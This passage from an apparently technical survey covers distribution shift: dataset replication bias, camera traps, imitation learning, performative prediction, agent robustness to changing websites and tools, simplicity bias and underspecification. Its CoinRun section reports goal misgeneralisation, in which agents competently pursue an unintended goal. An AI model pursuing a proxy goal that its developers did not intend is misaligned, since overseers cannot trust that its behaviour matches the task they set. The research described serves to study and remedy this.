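The first row is puzzling because the original images had an average frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so the new images should have been about as easy. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to noise in the frequencies, which were estimated from as few as ten workers per image.

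A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that each worker selects a clear picture with probability 0.9 and an ambiguous one with probability 0.6. Let p be the share of clear pictures in the source. If 8 of 10 workers select an image, the probability that it is clear is

p · 0.9⁸ · 0.1² / [p · 0.9⁸ · 0.1² + (1 − p) · 0.6⁸ · 0.4²].

If 90% of the original test images are clear, an original image with a score of 0.8 has a 94% chance of being clear. If only 40% of the new Flickr candidates are clear, a new image with the same score has a 52% chance, so it is much more likely to be an ambiguous picture that scored high by chance. With 40 workers and the same score, the chances are 98% and 81%, so adding workers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

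Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets of images to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replacements. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. So most of the drop came from a covariate shift, in which the replication had accidentally included a larger share of hard pictures. The models were sensitive to this shift even though the labels were correct.

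Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, selected images by their captions alone, without looking at the pictures. They searched the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images, for ImageNet's categories. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the resulting images than on ImageNet's, and the new images were more varied within each category. CLIP's accuracy differed by only 2 points between the two sets, so the new images were probably not much harder in general.

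Their explanation is that looking at an image lets the labeller's taste into the dataset. If K means that the collector keeps an image x of category y, then

P(x | y, K) = P(x | y) · P(K | x, y) / P(K | y).

Labellers are more likely to keep a typical picture of a dog than an odd one, so typical dogs become too common. If the collector reads only the caption t, the image can affect the decision only through t, and P(x | t, K) = P(x | t). The choice of captions can still skew the collection, but pictures with the same caption keep their natural variety. Recht and colleagues' test sets fit this account, since those with lower selection frequencies looked more like the LAION images. However, LAION's creators had already used CLIP to discard images that matched their captions poorly, so their selection also depended partly on the pictures.

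### The same animals in front of new cameras

Camera traps are fixed cameras that take a picture when they sense heat or movement, so no photographer chooses the shot. Biologists use them to monitor wildlife. Beery and colleagues used 57,868 images from 20 of these cameras in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and on pictures from nine new locations.

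The classifier misidentified 19.06% of the animals at familiar locations and 41.04% at new ones. The mix of species was similar overall, so label shift probably wasn't the main cause. A fixed camera photographs the same background thousands of times, which makes the background easy to learn. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animals, the error fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. Cropping removed more than half of the errors at both, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Some background remains in a crop, and lighting, camera type and viewing angle also vary between sites.

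Data shifts over time even at a single site. Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days because the vegetation and animals changed with the seasons, which made the test harder when the data was split at one date.

More varied training data seem to help. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) reports that a model tested in Gabon identified 90% of animals correctly at 227 camera stations it had not learned from. Magaldi (2026), in *DeepForestVisionV2*, reports robust results across sites for a model trained on 1.5 million photographs from several African countries, although the held-out test videos all came from Uganda. But *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), which covers British wildlife, describes new locations as a persistent difficulty. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Beery argued that even billions of images can't stay representative, because the world keeps changing. A new sensor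 in Google's Street View cars or the first snow of winter is enough to cause a shift.

Backgrounds still affect recent general-purpose models. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested three of them on Waterbirds, a set of artificial pictures with birds pasted onto land or water. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Qwen3-VL, an open model that accepts images and text, was instructed to ignore the background. It was right 86.5% of the time overall, but only 70.6% for its worst combination of bird and background. The image-segmentation model SAM 3 scored 64.1% overall and 38.0% on its worst combination, and CLIP scored 60.0% and 31.5%.

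Qwen3-VL's gap is smaller than the other two, but these numbers can't be compared directly with the camera-trap errors. Pasted birds look unnatural, and none of the three models was trained on this task. CLIP's overall score is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model may have had trouble with the categories as well as the backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer did not test the leading proprietary models.

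## Why an agent's experience changes with its behaviour

An agent, such as a robot or a program that operates a browser, gets much of its data by acting, so its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, affects what it sees. A fixed collection of web pages or photographs, by contrast, is the same for every model trained on it. If a robot's policy sends it left at a fork in a corridor 90% of the time, about 90% of its recordings from beyond the fork will show the left-hand rooms. If the robot then learns to prefer the right, most of its new recordings will show the right-hand rooms, even though the building has not changed.

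Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe this with a distribution over states, where a state is the agent's situation at one step. Let p_t(s) be the probability that an agent following policy π is in state s at step t. Over a task of T steps, the policy's state distribution is

d_π(s) = (1/T) · [p₁(s) + p₂(s) + … + p_T(s)].

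If each action has a cost between 0 and 1, the expected total cost of the policy is

J(π) = T · E[cost of π's action in s], where E is the average over states drawn from d_π.

In ordinary ERM, changing the model changes the loss on each example but not the distribution P. In J(π), the policy affects both the cost in each state and how often each state occurs. A developer can still save an agent's recordings as a fixed dataset, but the recordings cover only the states that the old policy visited, and a new policy trained on them will visit others.

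### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, an expert performs a task and a model learns to predict the expert's action in each state. Suppose the model gets a fraction ε = 0.01 of these actions wrong on held-out recordings, and the task lasts T = 100 steps. A developer might then expect about one mistake per task.

A model trained on recordings of an expert keeps its low error rate only while it stays in the kind of states the expert visits. For example, a car driven by such a model can leave the road after one wrong turn of the wheel. The expert never left the road, so the recordings don't show how to get back, and the model keeps making mistakes. If the chance of a first mistake is 1% at each step, the car completes a 100-step drive safely only 37% of the time, and on average it spends about 37 of the 100 steps off the road.

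Ross and Bagnell had proved in earlier work that plain copying adds at most εT² to the expert's cost. Here that bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100, or every step of the task. A model can reach it by always erring at the first step and never at later ones, because its average error over 100 steps is then only 1%, but it loses the whole run. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction example in which a model learns with the correct previous output as input but later has to use its own. With the same ε and T, their formula gives about 29 mistakes. The input to language models changes similarly, because they learn to continue text written by people and then continue text that includes their own words.

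The remedy is to get the expert's answer in the states that the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues do this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer records each state and the expert's action.
2. A model learns to predict the expert's actions from this dataset.
3. The model performs the task. In early rounds the expert can take over at some steps, so that a poor model doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.
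4. The expert says what the right action would have been in each state along the way.
5. The developer adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new model on all of it, and returns to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the model that did best in validation.

For the car, the dataset now includes views from the grass, labelled with the steering needed to get back to the road.

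If the model's error rate is ε on the states it visits, the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, the bound is 1. If recovery takes five steps, the bound is 5. If the car can drive off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 100. So DAgger helps most with mistakes that the expert can undo.

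The comparison between 100 and 1 overstates DAgger's advantage somewhat, because it assumes a 1% error in both cases. The learner's own states are more varied than the expert's and may be harder to label correctly. DAgger guarantees only that, after enough rounds and with a suitable loss function, one of its models does nearly as well on its own states as the best single model does on all the states collected. The expert also has to label many states. Still, DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros.

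### Predictions that change the population

A model that only makes predictions can also change its own data if people act on what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to a customer who seems likely to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. AI-written text also affects later training data as it spreads on the web.

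Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of the data after the bank starts using that model. The model is *performatively stable* if no other parameters have a lower expected loss on D(θ):

θ = the value of θ′ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ′)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Retraining a stable model on the data that follow its release gives the same model again.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the default rate is 10% plus half the rate the bank predicts. A bank that starts by predicting 0% sees 10% of its customers default. It retrains and predicts 10%, and the rate rises to 15%. The next models predict 15%, 17.5% and 18.75%, and the predictions approach the stable point of 20%. There the prediction is exactly right, even though half of the defaults result from the bank's own interest rates. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023)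 compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model.

A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. At the stable point, the average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the bank predicted 0% for everyone, only 10% would default, so the average squared error would be 0.10 even though the bank would miss every default.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

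- The loss is strongly convex in the parameters, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ.
- The loss is smooth, which means that its slope changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data.
- A change in the parameters moves the data distribution by at most κ times as much, and κ is less than γ/β.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most κβ/γ. In the bank example, κ = 0.5 and β = γ = 2, so the distance halves each time.

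Without these conditions, retraining can keep cycling between the same models. Suppose an app forecasts the chance of a traffic jam on a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge whenever the forecast is at least 50%. A high forecast keeps the bridge clear, so the next model predicts no jam. Everyone then takes the bridge, and the model after that predicts a jam with certainty, so no single forecast is stable. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) discusses a solution that works however the population reacts, which is to choose at random from a mixture of models. The app could forecast 49.9% or 50.1% with equal probability each day. Half of the days would have jams, and no fixed forecast would do noticeably better on those same days.

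*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three conditions fails. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't cover large models, although retraining them may still converge in practice. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data distribution. The way customers respond to the bank is therefore an invariant relation, even though the data keep shifting. A bank that learned this relation could predict the effect of a new model before using it.

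### CoinRun and the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to increase that reward. This doesn't require an expert, but the developer still chooses the tasks, and a gap in those tasks can make two different goals look the same.

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Hitting an obstacle is fatal, and touching the coin gives the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this kind. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place.

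The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level. The obstacles varied across the 100,000 levels, but the coin was always on the same side, so more levels of the same kind would not have separated the two goals.

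Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple policy that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the agent's path. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may just reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Armstrong and colleagues also promote a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. It explored 50 of the new levels without reward and produced two candidate goals, and a person chose the right one. After more training towards that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. So a single human choice helped a lot, although the method also had access to the new kind of level before the test.

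A simpler solution is to vary the coin's position during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for the coin, and more randomisation helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent also coped with coins elsewhere. Mazes needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner, then widened the area where the cheese could appear. The mouse kept relying on location until that area was quite large. This is good evidence that varied data can remove a spurious correlation, provided that the developer varies the right feature.

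A wrong goal can also be hard to identify from behaviour. Each CoinRun agent had an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest values near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin did not clearly change its estimates. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agents that reached it kept going right and passed through it all 114 times. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

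### Websites and tools that change

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and what has happened so far, writes an action such as a click or a call to a software tool, and reads the result. The agent's surroundings change whenever someone redesigns a website or updates a tool.

Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions with designs from different eras of the web. The tasks and the underlying content stayed the same, so differences in success came from the design. They then trained small models to imitate a stronger agent's successful runs. These are the success rates of Qwen-3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

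| Versions used in training | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| v1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| v5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| v1 to v5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on version 1 raised the success rate on that version by one point and lowered it on version 5 by nine. After training on five versions, the success rate was nearly the same on the sixth, which the model had not seen. But that training set also had about five times as many examples, and Ishmam and Marino found that more examples raised success rates. The extra examples probably explain some of the improvement, but they explain less convincingly why the scores became so even across versions.

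The form of the input also affects success rates. Across the versions, Qwen-3 VL 8B, which accepts images, had success rates of 2.6% to 21.4% when given screenshots with labelled elements, and 19.4% to 27.5% when given a text description of the page. A redesign usually changes the look of a page more than its text and structure.

The interface to an agent's tools can change while the tools still do the same things. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) distinguishes three such changes: outdated examples in a tool's description, renamed parameters, and extra tools with similar descriptions. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) sets up a larger shift by merging 13 household tools into 5. The command to move to a drawer then needs a different format, and the old format returns an error. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026)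 warns that an agent that saves successful tool calls for reuse can accumulate outdated ones as its tools change.

An error message shows an agent that something has changed, but a tool can also return a wrong value that looks plausible. *Accepted but Wrong* (Kraishan, 2026) found that agents were much less likely to flag such values than explicit errors.

### Skills in unfamiliar environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills from reinforcement learning carry over to new environments. They trained a model on one environment at a time and tested it on all five: a web shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a text version of Minecraft (TextCraft), household tasks (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI).

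Skills transferred well within an environment. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on only the easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Transfer between environments was much weaker, with the same model gaining an average of about 41 points in the environment it trained on and 3.4 points in the others. Some pairs of environments showed more transfer than this average. For example, training on SearchQA raised the model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07, probably because both tasks reward good search queries.

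Training on BabyAI had the opposite effect and reduced the WebShop score to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think that the model learned to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide. This would be a spurious relation like the coin's position. But the same training raised the WebShop score of a 3-billion-parameter model from 15.30 to 28.36, so dependence on the list can't fully explain the lower score.

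Xi and colleagues trained models on several environments and got good results in all of them, whether they mixed the tasks or trained on one environment after another. A model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 86.32 on WebShop, compared with 86.50 before the TextCraft training. In TimeWarp, by contrast, training on an old design after a newer one reduced performance on the newer one. One possible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, which are closer to what the model already does than a teacher's examples would be. Neither result is strong evidence about environments outside the training mix. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that developers need far more varied environments, because agents trained in a few fixed ones often fail when the rules change.

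Another approach is to train the agent to predict what its actions will do. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) added this task to reinforcement learning on ALFWorld. Success in unseen ALFWorld rooms rose from 66.7% to 76.3%, and success on WebShop rose from 5.7% to 10.8%. In a separate test on familiar environments, shuffling the outcomes removed most of the benefit, so the agent needed correct information about cause and effect. This fits a theorem that agents must learn a causal model to cope with a wide enough range of shifts. However, the agent still failed at most WebShop tasks, so it had not learned everything it needed.

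*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports broader transfer for a model that only predicts how environments respond. Reinforcement learning on data from a computer terminal raised its terminal score from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose by 11.5 points on software engineering, 11.8 on search and 5.0 on a set of other tools. The developers conclude that the model learned general knowledge about how environments work. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so the training may have mostly brought out knowledge the model already had.

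Most of these agents had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so the drops may be larger or smaller in those models. The researchers also stopped training before the test, so the failures don't show that agents can't adapt.

### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents should keep learning while in use, and that their own experience should become their main source of data. They think useful human data are running out in fields such as mathematics and coding, whereas an agent's experience can keep improving as the agent does. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking program, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical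 Olympiad.

They also expect such agents to handle distribution shift better, since an agent that keeps learning can adjust when hardware breaks or society changes. AlphaProof is weak evidence for this, because the rules of proof stayed the same throughout. CoinRun gives some indirect support. An agent that kept learning would get no reward when it ran past the coin, and the 2% result suggests it wouldn't need many such levels to change its behaviour.

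This depends on the reward still being available after release. A game can detect whether the character touched the coin, but a shopping agent may get no signal when it buys the wrong item. Silver and Sutton suggest basing rewards on measurable results, such as exam scores or heart rate, and adjusting them with feedback from users. They accept that this doesn't guarantee the agent will pursue the right goal, and that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts independently for long periods.

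An agent can also keep learning without collecting the data it needs. The bank in the earlier example kept retraining and settled on a prediction that its own interest rates had helped to make true. A robot that has stopped turning right at the fork will learn nothing new about the rooms on the right unless it sometimes explores them.

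## Why minimising training error picks up correlations that fail

The standard example of a correlation that fails is the one between animal and background in photographs of cows and camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* presents it as a thought experiment, which goes back to the camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues. Most of the cows appear in green pastures, and most of the camels in deserts. A neural network trained on these photographs reaches a low training error but misclassifies easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

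The training procedure worked as intended here, because the background does predict the animal in these photographs. Bottou's *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance* gives a similar example, in which a system that recognised actions in photographs labelled people as "giving a phone call" when they were only near a phone. In a collection of still images that label is usually right, since people rarely photograph someone standing next to an unused phone. In films the correlation is weaker, because some frames show the person just before or after the call.

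### A simple rule plus memorised exceptions

A rule based only on the background can't bring the training error to zero, because a few cows in the training set stand on sand. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) proposes that networks quickly learn a simple pattern that fits most of the training examples, and memorise the few that contradict it.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 training photographs have the usual background. A network that classifies by background and memorises the 100 exceptions gets every training photograph right. On new photographs from the same distribution it is right 90% of the time, which may look decent. If half of the new photographs have the unusual background, it is right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

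Experiments provide good evidence that networks tend to rely on simple patterns, which is called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined a handwritten digit and a photograph into one picture. A 0 always came with a car, and a 1 always came with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these pictures perfectly. When the researchers swapped the digits at random, the networks did no better than chance, but swapping the vehicles had essentially no effect. The networks had not used the vehicles, even though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

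The preference can persist even when the simple feature is the worse predictor. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes. They made artificial data with one simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and 49 complex features that each predicted it perfectly. Small networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and got all the test examples right. When the simple feature was included, the networks did not use the complex features and got about 95% of the test examples right. Their training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%, so they had probably memorised most of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong, as Lopez-Paz's hypothesis predicts.

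These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the spurious features in real data are usually the simple ones. That seems plausible for backgrounds, since the colour green is easier to recognise than a cow.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, tested the other half of the hypothesis with an artificial version of the cows and camels. Each example had a core feature that depended on the label, like the shape of the animal, and a background feature that matched the label in 90% of training examples but only 50% of test examples. They made the background feature larger in scale so that the model would learn it faster.

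In one version of the data, the examples had no features besides the background and the core feature. The model learned the background first, but it could then reduce its remaining errors only by giving more weight to the core feature, so it did well on new exceptions. In the other version, each example also had its own random numbers, like the irrelevant details of a photograph. The model used these to memorise the exceptions, reached zero training loss, and did badly on new exceptions. The spurious correlation therefore caused lasting errors only when the model also memorised the exceptions.

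With the log loss, each training example raises the model's score for the correct label by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label. For an exception with p = 0.1, 1 − p is 0.9. Once the model has memorised the exception and p has risen to 0.999, 1 − p is only 0.001, so the model learns little more from it about the shape of a cow.

Bayat and colleagues also proved a version of this for linear models with a very large training set. If the background matches the label in even slightly more than half of the training examples (over 50.1%), the model follows the background on practically every new example. The proof assumes that each example has enough random numbers to tell it apart from the others, and that the background feature is large enough compared with those numbers.

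Real images show similar signs. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos pasted onto land or water backgrounds, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 72.6% for the worst combination of bird and background. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much including a picture in the training set raised the probability of its correct label. The effect was larger for birds on the unusual background. They then raised the loss on pictures that a model got wrong when it had not trained on them. This reduced memorisation and raised the worst-combination accuracy to 88.1%, while the average fell to 90.4%. The result supports the hypothesis, although emphasising rare pictures could also help for other reasons.

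Memorisation isn't always harmful. Bayat and colleagues found that a model trained on a regression task with noisy targets could learn the true curve and memorise only the leftover noise, which did little harm to its predictions on new inputs. When the random features were ten times larger, the model relied on them more and learned the curve only partly.

It is less clear how far this explanation applies to large language models. No model can predict every next word of web text, so the loss stays well above zero and some pressure to learn better patterns remains. But a model may still memorise particular passages, and Bayat and colleagues leave that case to future work.

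### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network will move from a simple feature to a better one. They treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels of N examples, one can first send a model and then send corrections to its predictions. Apart from a part that is the same for every model, the expected cost in bits is

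L + N · D,

where L is the length of the model's description and D is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. An ideal compressor chooses the model with the lowest total.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, one model uses only the background, another uses only the animal's shape, and a third uses everything, including subtle clues to where each photograph was taken. Those clues help because the mix of animals differs between places.

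| Model | L | D | Cost at N = 10,000 | Cost at N = 100,000 | Cost at N = 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 1,000 | 0.3 | **4,000** | 31,000 | 601,000 |
| Shape | 10,000 | 0.1 | 11,000 | **20,000** | 210,000 |
| Everything | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | **100,000** |

With little data, the background model has the shortest total description, counting both the model and its prediction errors. At 45,000 examples, the shape model's total becomes shorter than the background model's, because its better predictions now save more than its longer description adds. Above 900,000 examples, the model that uses everything has the shortest total, and it can fail in a place that wasn't in the training data. More data therefore first makes the chosen model more robust and later less so.

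Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with two added features. One was a colour, which is a simple but unreliable clue to the label. The other was a watermark, which is predictive but hard to learn because it comes from a set of patterns that differs between environments. They report that neural networks moved between features as the theory predicts. However, the task is small and partly synthetic, and a real network isn't an ideal compressor.

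The theory partly supports the view that, with enough varied data, no special method is needed to find stable relations. More varied environments make the background a worse predictor, so the network needs fewer examples before it switches to using the shape. But a larger sample from the same few environments can make it worthwhile for the network to learn the peculiarities of each one.

### When the unstable input really helps

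In the cow example, the shape of the animal is enough to give the right answer. Often, though, an unstable input contains information that the stable one lacks, and then even a perfect learner with unlimited data will use it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* illustrates this with a regression on two inputs:

X₁ has mean 0 and variance e²,

Y = X₁ + N₁, where the noise N₁ has variance e²,

X₂ = Y + N₂, where the noise N₂ has variance 1.

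All three sources of randomness are independent. For example, X₁ could be upstream rainfall (measured from its average), Y a river's level, and X₂ the reading of a gauge in the river. Rain affects the level, and the level affects the gauge's reading.

Consider a prediction of the form aX₁ + bX₂. Substituting the equations above gives its error:

Y − aX₁ − bX₂ = (1 − a − b)X₁ + (1 − b)N₁ − bN₂.

Because the three terms are independent and have mean zero, the average squared error is

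(1 − a − b)² · e² + (1 − b)² · e² + b² · 1.

The first term disappears if a = 1 − b. Setting the derivative of the rest with respect to b to zero gives −2(1 − b)e² + 2b = 0, so the best weights are

a = 1/(e² + 1) and b = e²/(e² + 1).

These weights depend on e², so they differ between environments. If the prediction uses only X₁, the best weight is 1 whatever e² is, so the relation between X₁ and Y is invariant. ERM doesn't select this relation because ignoring the gauge increases the training error. At e² = 1, both weights are 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, compared with 1 for the prediction from X₁ alone.

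Now suppose that the conditions change but the weights don't.

| Conditions in use | Error with both inputs | Error with X₁ only |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.5 | 1 |
| Variance of X₂'s noise rises from 1 to 100 | 25.25 | 1 |
| e² rises from 1 to 4 | 1.25 | 4 |

In the second row, the gauge has become unreliable, and the error is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 100 = 25.25. In the third row, the gauge works as before but the river has become harder to predict from the rain, so the error is 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. Retraining would reduce this to 0.8, but even with the old weights, using both inputs is still much better than using the stable one alone.

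The gain from stability therefore depends on which mechanism shifts, how far, and in which direction. With weights of 0.5, using both inputs is better as long as the variance of the gauge's noise is less than three times e². At e² = 1, that variance can triple before ignoring the gauge becomes better. If the gauge doesn't change, ignoring it is better only when e² falls below one third.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* judges predictors by their worst error over a very wide set of environments, including one where X₂ is set to a million regardless of Y. Any fixed nonzero weight on X₂ produces an enormous error there, so only the predictor that uses X₁ alone has bounded error. Collecting data from several environments doesn't help if the best weight on X₂ is high in all of them. With training environments at e² = 10 and e² = 20, the best weights on X₂ are 0.91 and 0.95, and training on any mixture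 of the two gives a weight in between.

Preparing for the worst case is reasonable if gauges often break and a wrong forecast is dangerous, but otherwise it can waste good information. Arjovsky (2019) notes in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* that assumptions about the data can hold for some tasks and be false for others.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the regression, the training data favour one set of weights, but in other cases several very different models fit the data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those models may behave differently after a shift, and the validation score gives no reason to prefer one of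 them.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which an infected person stays infectious for D days on average and passes on the disease at a rate β per day. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Growth of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, compared with about 4.5% in the second. Because both fit the early case counts, the forecast depends on the values from which the fitting procedure happened to start. Separate evidence about how long patients stay infectious would distinguish the two cases.

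Lopez-Paz gives a similar example from arithmetic. A network that adds two three-digit binary numbers can reach zero loss by learning how to carry, or by memorising a table of the only 64 possible pairs. Both solutions give the same answers for three-digit numbers but differ when a number has four digits.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real medical data. They made 1,000 linear models that predicted pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so they grouped these variants and gave each model a different selection of one variant per group. The models were about equally accurate for British people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their accuracy varied much more for people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy in the two populations was only 0.135, so accuracy in the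 first population only weakly predicted accuracy in the second.

Deep networks can differ for even more trivial reasons. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image network that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Their ImageNet accuracies were nearly identical, at 75.9% with a spread of about 0.1 points. The researchers found that arbitrary choices like the seed affected how well models handled specific changes in the data or met specific requirements, in applications covering vision, medical imaging, language and health records.

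Underspecification differs from the river example, where every well-trained model would rely on the gauge and fail if the gauge broke. D'Amour and colleagues cite a case similar to the river example, a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Retraining with a new seed probably wouldn't help in such cases, because the feature improves accuracy on the training distribution. Underspecification is easier to fix in one way, since one of the models with the best validation scores may already stay accurate under the shift. Finding that model takes further tests or knowledge about the problem, but using it needn't reduce accuracy on familiar data.

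### Low loss doesn't always mean more correct answers

Developers also choose between models by their loss, and this can go wrong even without a spurious correlation. Log loss depends both on whether the most probable answer is correct and on how much probability the model gives it. Lopez-Paz compares four cases for a question with two possible answers:

| Prediction | Probability of the correct answer | Log loss |
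|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Hesitant and right | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Hesitant and wrong | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.01 | 4.6 |

The two hesitant predictions have almost the same loss, although only one is right. The two wrong predictions count equally as errors, but one has more than six times the loss of the other.

A less accurate model can have a lower average loss. Suppose model A is right 85% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99. Its average loss is 0.85 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 4.6, or about 0.70. Model B is right 80% of the time but gives its answers a probability of 0.8, so its loss is 0.50. Model C is right 90% of the time but gives its answers a probability of 0.6, so its loss is 0.55. Model B has the lowest loss and the lowest accuracy. Model A does slightly worse than a model that always gives a probability of 0.5, whose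 loss is 0.69.

Choosing B can be reasonable for someone who has to act on its stated probabilities, because they match how often it is right. It is a mistake if the user only needs as many correct answers as possible.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, studied this problem for perplexity, a common measure of language models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss, so both measures rank models in the same order. The researchers worked out how much accuracy a model must gain to justify an increase in confidence. For two possible answers and a constant confidence c, a model matches an average loss of ℓ when its accuracy is

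(ℓ + ln(1 − c)) / (ln(1 − c) − ln c).

A model with a confidence of 0.99 needs an accuracy of about 89% to match model B's loss of 0.50. As confidence approaches 1, the required accuracy approaches 100%.

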